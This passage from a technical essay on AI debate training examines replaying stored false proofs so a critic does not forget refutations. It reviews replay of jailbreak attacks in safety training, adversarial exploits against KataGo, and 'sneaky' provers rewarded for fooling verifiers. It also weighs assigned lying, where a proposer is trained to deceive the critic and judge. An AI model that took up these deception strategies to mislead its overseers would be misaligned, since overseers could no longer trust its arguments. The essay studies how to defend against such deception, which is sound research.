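Replay therefore needs far fewer extra debates per lie than drawing from a pool. In the earlier pool of 100 stored proposers, five used the bad division half of the time, so only 2.5% of pool debates contained it. To show the critic that lie once per 100 ordinary debates, developers would have to add either 40 pool debates or one replayed proof.

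### How a stored proof trains the critic

Suppose the current proposer never divides by $x - 2$. The developers take an old proof that does and insert it into a debate in place of a new proposal. The current critic writes several critiques of it, the judge gives a verdict on each, and training makes the more successful critiques more likely. The old proof is only an input to the critic, and training doesn't reward anyone for writing it, so the proposer doesn't learn to produce it. The critic's training is still on-policy because the current critic writes the critiques, even though no current model would write the proof.

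Mixing old lies with new proposals can distort the rewards. In the running example, a critic at its best wins 90% of debates against the bad division and 40% against honest proofs. If training compared each critique with the batch average, almost any critique of an old lie, even a vague one, would look good. Yu and colleagues had the reverse problem in safety training, where the replayed attacks tended to be harder than the new ones. They compared each response only with other responses to the same prompt, which works in both cases.

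With this kind of comparison, the critic learns little from a lie it has mastered. If it writes four critiques of each proof and succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed in 66% of cases, and those groups give no training signal. At a 50% success rate, only 12.5% of groups give no signal. Replay therefore gives a stronger training signal once the critic's skill has begun to decline.

Deciding which proofs belong in the store is harder. Saving every proof that the judge rejects could fill the store with honest proofs. For example, if 1% of proposals are lies, the critic exposes 90% of them, and the judge also rejects 40% of honest proofs, then only about 2% of the rejected proofs are false. Using questions with known answers avoids this problem, but debate is meant for questions whose answers aren't known.

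The critic might also memorise a stored proof or, as with old proposers in a pool, recognise its style. Developers can vary the lie by replacing $x - 2$ with $x + 5$, have the current model rewrite the proof in its own style, and mix in old proofs that are correct. They should also keep some families of lies out of the store for testing, because testing on stored lies would measure how well the critic remembers its training examples.

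### How much replay a refutation needs

Let $r$ be the share of training debates that replay one particular lie. When the proposer no longer tells that lie, the critic's equation in the model of lying and refutation skill becomes

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = b\,r\,(1-q) - d\,q,$$

and the skill settles where practice balances forgetting:

$$q^* = \frac{br}{br + d}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{q^*}{1-q^*} = \frac{br}{d}.$$

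The odds that the critic exposes the lie are therefore proportional to the replay share. With the earlier constants, $b = 1$ and $d = 0.01$, high levels of skill quickly become expensive:

| Skill to maintain | Replay share per lie | Unrelated lies that would fill all of training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67% | 150 |
| 50% | 1% | 100 |
| 90% | 9% | 11 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |

Replaying a lie in slightly more than 1% of debates, or about five in a step of 512, is enough to keep it from returning, as with lies supplied by an opponent pool. But protecting the critic against 100 unrelated lies at this rate would leave no room for ordinary debates.

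The budget depends on the ratio of $d$ to $b$, which is unknown for debate critics. If forgetting were 100 times slower, each lie would need a hundredth as much of the training, and about 1,100 unrelated lies at 90% would take up all of it. A language model can write far more false arguments than that.

Replay is practical only if learning to refute one lie helps with others. Suppose that practice against one of the 200 lies that cancel a possibly zero factor helps half as much against each of the others. Spreading 2% of training evenly over these lies would then keep the critic's skill at about 50% against all of them. If practice against one lie didn't help with the others, the same 2% would keep it at only about 1%.

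Marek and colleagues found that replay can work very well when the old tasks are few and well defined. They trained a tiny language model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Training on these examples along with the new task's examples eliminated forgetting. Debate developers could do the same, but they would have to copy the model while it still lies, because an honest model would mostly generate honest proofs.

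*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) notes that when stored examples are plentiful, compute and the model's ability to learn new things can become the limiting factors. It also describes an older method, MIR, which selects the examples that new training is most likely to disrupt. In debate, those would be the lies whose refutation gradients conflict most with the gradients from honest debates.

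### Replaying attacks in safety training

DACE, the method that Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, gives the most direct evidence on replay in a contest between language models. The method stores attacks that succeed against the defender. For each one it keeps two counts, $s$ for tests in which the attack succeeded and $f$ for tests in which the defender resisted. The estimated threat is

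$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + s}{2 + s + f}.$$

A new entry starts with $s = 1$ and $f = 0$, so its estimate is 0.67. Training then works as follows.

1. At the start of each round, the program multiplies all counts by 0.9, so that old evidence matters less.
2. Before each defender update, it draws a random number for every stored attack. The draws average $\hat{p}$ and vary more when the counts are small.
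3. It replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws alongside 64 new ones.
4. The defender answers each attack four times. If any answer to a replayed attack is unsafe, the program adds 1 to that attack's $s$, and otherwise it adds 1 to $f$.
5. It deletes a replayed attack if $\hat{p}$ is below 0.45 and the two counts add up to more than 2.

The random draws give uncertain attacks another chance. A single refusal doesn't remove an attack, because the defender may have been lucky and the attack might still be dangerous. Ignoring the decay, one successful defence lowers a new attack's estimate to 0.5, and a second lowers it to 0.4, which is low enough for deletion.

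To measure forgetting, Yu and colleagues took 4,000 attacks from each of three points in training and tried them on the final defender from the same run. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| When the attacks entered the store | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Around step 100 | 7.29% | 24.48% |
| Around step 200 | 7.75% | 20.09% |
| Around step 300 | 8.13% | 12.76% |

Without replay, the oldest attacks worked best, which is what forgetting would produce. With replay, an attack's age made almost no difference. In the cross-play table mentioned earlier, no old attacker succeeded more than 1.88% of the time against a later defender.

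This is good evidence that replay helps, but it has gaps. Yu and colleagues trained each version only once, and the attacks in each column came from that run's own attacker, so the columns don't compare identical attacks. They also don't report how well the defender resisted the early attacks midway through training, so some of the 24.48% may be attacks that it never learned to resist.

Replay helped much more when the store contained many kinds of attack. On a benchmark of adversarial requests, adding replay to a system without DACE's reward for variety lowered the attack success rate only from 19.8% to 17.8%. In the full system, which includes that reward, replay lowered the rate from 16.0% to 6.8%. Replaying near-duplicate attacks apparently adds little to training on current ones.

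However, those benchmark figures come from the same safety judge that supplied the training reward. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, the full system's rate was 25.7%, compared with 26.2% for MAGIC, the earlier method that DACE builds on. The gap on this benchmark therefore shrank from 13 points to 0.5, although it remained large under another independent judge.

DACE's deletion rule would need changing for debate. It removes attacks that the defender has learned to resist, but a critic may later forget how to refute a lie that it now refutes reliably. A debate store should keep such lies and retest the critic on them occasionally. Even then, the critic could forget a lie before it is retested. At five replayed debates per step, going once through a store of 4,000 lies takes 800 steps, whereas the critic in the two-weight example fell from 90% to below 40% in 87 steps.

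### Known exploits and new variants in Go

KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human, has a weakness that amateurs can understand. It misjudges the danger to ring-shaped groups of stones, so an attacker can get it to build one and then capture the group. The attacker that discovered this weakness otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives the initial share as 0.08%, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, so in this case a very small replay share was enough to defend against a known exploit.

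When training starts from a stored position instead of replaying a complete game, the current program plays both sides from that point. A debate could likewise start from an old false proof, with the current proposer defending it against the current critic. The critic would have to answer up-to-date rebuttals, which a fixed transcript can't provide. Developers could exclude the proposer's half of the debate from the training update so that the proposer doesn't learn to defend lies.

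KataGo's defence didn't extend to new variants. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the updated versions, with these results (more search makes KataGo stronger):

| New attack | KataGo version | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different exploit, in which KataGo gives away two stones | December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| A variant of the ring attack | December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
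| A variant with a larger ring | May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

By May 2024, KataGo had also trained on positions from the first two of these attacks, but the larger-ring attack still beat it in more than half of games.

Tseng and colleagues then tried nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final program beat every earlier attacker it had trained against. They attribute this to a training window large enough to hold data from all previous rounds, so the program was in effect replaying old attacks. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much compute as the program, won 81% of their games at 512 search steps per move. At 4,096 steps the attacker won only 4%, so the training had made the program harder to exploit when it had more time to search.

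KataGo's problem was therefore a failure to generalise from old attacks, rather than a poor memory for them. People easily recognise the variants and find them no harder to defend against than the originals. The same failure could undermine the replay budget, which depends on a refutation of one lie carrying over to others in the same family. A debate critic might do better because, unlike a Go network, it can put a general rule into words, such as checking every value that makes a cancelled factor zero.

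Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. For debate, this suggests that most of the compute may go to finding new lies rather than replaying old ones.

### A role that produces new errors

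The prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues combines replay with a steady supply of new errors. These errors come from "sneaky" provers, which are rewarded for wrong solutions that fool a smaller verifier. Training alternates between the verifier and the prover and uses grade-school math problems with known answers.

In each round, the researchers train a verifier from the same starting weights. Its training examples are solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, and half of the solutions are correct. The researchers then train a prover against this verifier, instructing the prover to be "helpful" in half of cases and "sneaky" in the rest. The next round starts with fresh models, and only the mixture of solutions changes.

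Restarting prevents the kind of forgetting that threatens a debate critic, because each verifier learns old and new errors together. But a debater that takes a long time to train would have to repeat that training with each restart. Old errors can also become scarce in the training mixture, because each new round takes up part of it while the number of solutions per problem stays fixed.

According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a trick that worked on one verifier no longer worked on the next, so the sneaky prover had to find another. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones had a single small flaw. In one from the fourth round, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution's only error is to give 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates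 buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75.

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training separate sneaky provers against them under three reward schemes and counting the training steps each prover needed to find an exploit. The number generally rose over five rounds. When the verifier was about a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by pretraining compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from after the initial round. When it was a thousandth of the size, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the last round.

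These results support practice on old and new errors together, but they don't separate their effects. The researchers also tuned the mixture's proportions according to whether robustness rose from round to round, so the rise partly results from that choice. And unlike a debate critic, the verifier only has to give a score, not explain the error to a judge.

When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, using one model as both proposer and critic in debate could have a similar weakness, although a separate judge decides the debate.

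The other involved a reward that prioritised being correct or incorrect, as the role required, over being convincing. The helpful and sneaky provers then developed such different styles that a very small model could tell them apart. The verifier could identify the sneaky prover without checking the mathematics, and it did not become steadily harder to fool. A debate critic could take the same shortcut if lies always came from a proposer with a recognisable style.

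### Assigned lying in debate

Debate training could adopt the sneaky role by instructing the proposer to lie in a small share of debates. Unlike replay, this would produce lies aimed at the current critic, including ones that no earlier proposer had told.

It would also break the principle that no debater has to lie. Irving and colleagues gave two reasons for that principle in 2018. Developers do not know in advance what it means to fool a human judge, so they can't easily define the task, and a system without assigned liars avoids explicitly training agents to deceive.

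Defining a lie is manageable when the correct answers are known. Kirchner and colleagues could check whether a sneaky solution was wrong and withhold reward if it was correct. This check matters because the proposer that Kenton and colleagues instructed to give wrong answers ended up solving the problems. On an open research question, nobody could be sure that a debater assigned to lie was giving a false answer.

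Training deception is riskier when the same weights also produce the honest answers. Suppose an assigned liar finds a new lie that the critic catches only 30% of the time. The lie wins 70% of its debates, while honest proofs win 60%. The ordinary proposer uses the same weights, so it may become more likely to tell the lie just when lying wins more often than honesty.

How long this danger lasts depends on how quickly the critic learns. In the model with $b = 1$ and $d = 0.01$, if 5% of debates contain the new lie, the critic's skill rises from 30% to the threshold of 40% in about 3.5 steps. If learning and forgetting are both 100 times slower, this takes about 350 steps. Assigned lying could therefore cause the relapse it is supposed to prevent, especially if the critic learns slowly.

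Kirchner and colleagues used one model with different prompts as both the helpful and the sneaky prover. The helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, and they think the two roles may have interfered with each other because they shared weights. The sneaky prompt presented the flaw in the solution as a study aid for the user, but training still rewarded solutions that misled the verifier.

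Removing the instruction to lie does not necessarily solve the problem. In another version of the game, Kirchner and colleagues gave the prover no role and rewarded it only for a high score from the verifier, and it still learned to write wrong solutions that looked right. They trained the prover until its accuracy on the training problems fell below 20%, then added its solutions to the next verifier's training data. Verifiers generally became harder to exploit in this version too.

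A safer option would be to copy the current debater, train the copy to fool the critic and judge, save its false proofs for replay, and then delete the copy. The deployed model would practise refuting the lies without earning reward for telling them. This fits the purpose of the original principle better than a lying role in shared weights, though it still creates a skilled liar for a while. Yu and colleagues take a related precaution by withholding their attacker's weights from the public release of DACE.

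The copy would need regular replacement, because lies aimed at an old critic become less useful as the critic changes. If finding lies takes as much compute as finding attacks in Go, this could take more compute than the debate training itself. Editing correct proofs automatically would take less, because a program could insert a bad division into any suitable solution without training a liar. But this method wouldn't select errors for persuasiveness, so it would mainly help against mistakes that developers already know how to describe.

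### Keeping the weights close to an earlier critic

Another approach is to restrict how far training can move the weights that a refutation uses. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, saves the weights $\theta^*$ of a good checkpoint and estimates how important each weight is to the old skill. Later training minimises

$$L_o(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

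where $L_o$ is the loss on current debates, $F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Developers need old lies once, to estimate the importances, but they don't have to replay them afterwards.

In the earlier two-weight example, the critic starts at a skill of 90%, both weights have an importance of 0.09, and honest debates push the skill down without limit. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty balances that push when the skill reaches about 87%. With $\lambda = 1$, it does so at about 24%, well below the level at which lying becomes worthwhile. A larger $\lambda$ protects the refutation better, but it also limits what the critic could gain from changing those weights. The penalty also doesn't teach the critic to refute a lie that the saved checkpoint would have missed.

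A KL penalty restricts the model's behaviour instead of its weights. The reference model for the penalty should be a checkpoint from when the critic was at its best. In the running example, the critic catches the bad division only 20% of the time at the start of training, so a penalty for moving away from the starting model could reduce its skill.

A penalty calculated only on honest debates may not protect the refutation, as the earlier bound on forgetting showed. Marek and colleagues compared methods in a language-modelling test, with one training run per method. A KL penalty calculated on replayed data led to the least forgetting, slightly less than ordinary training on the same data. For a debate critic, the replayed data would have to include the old lies.
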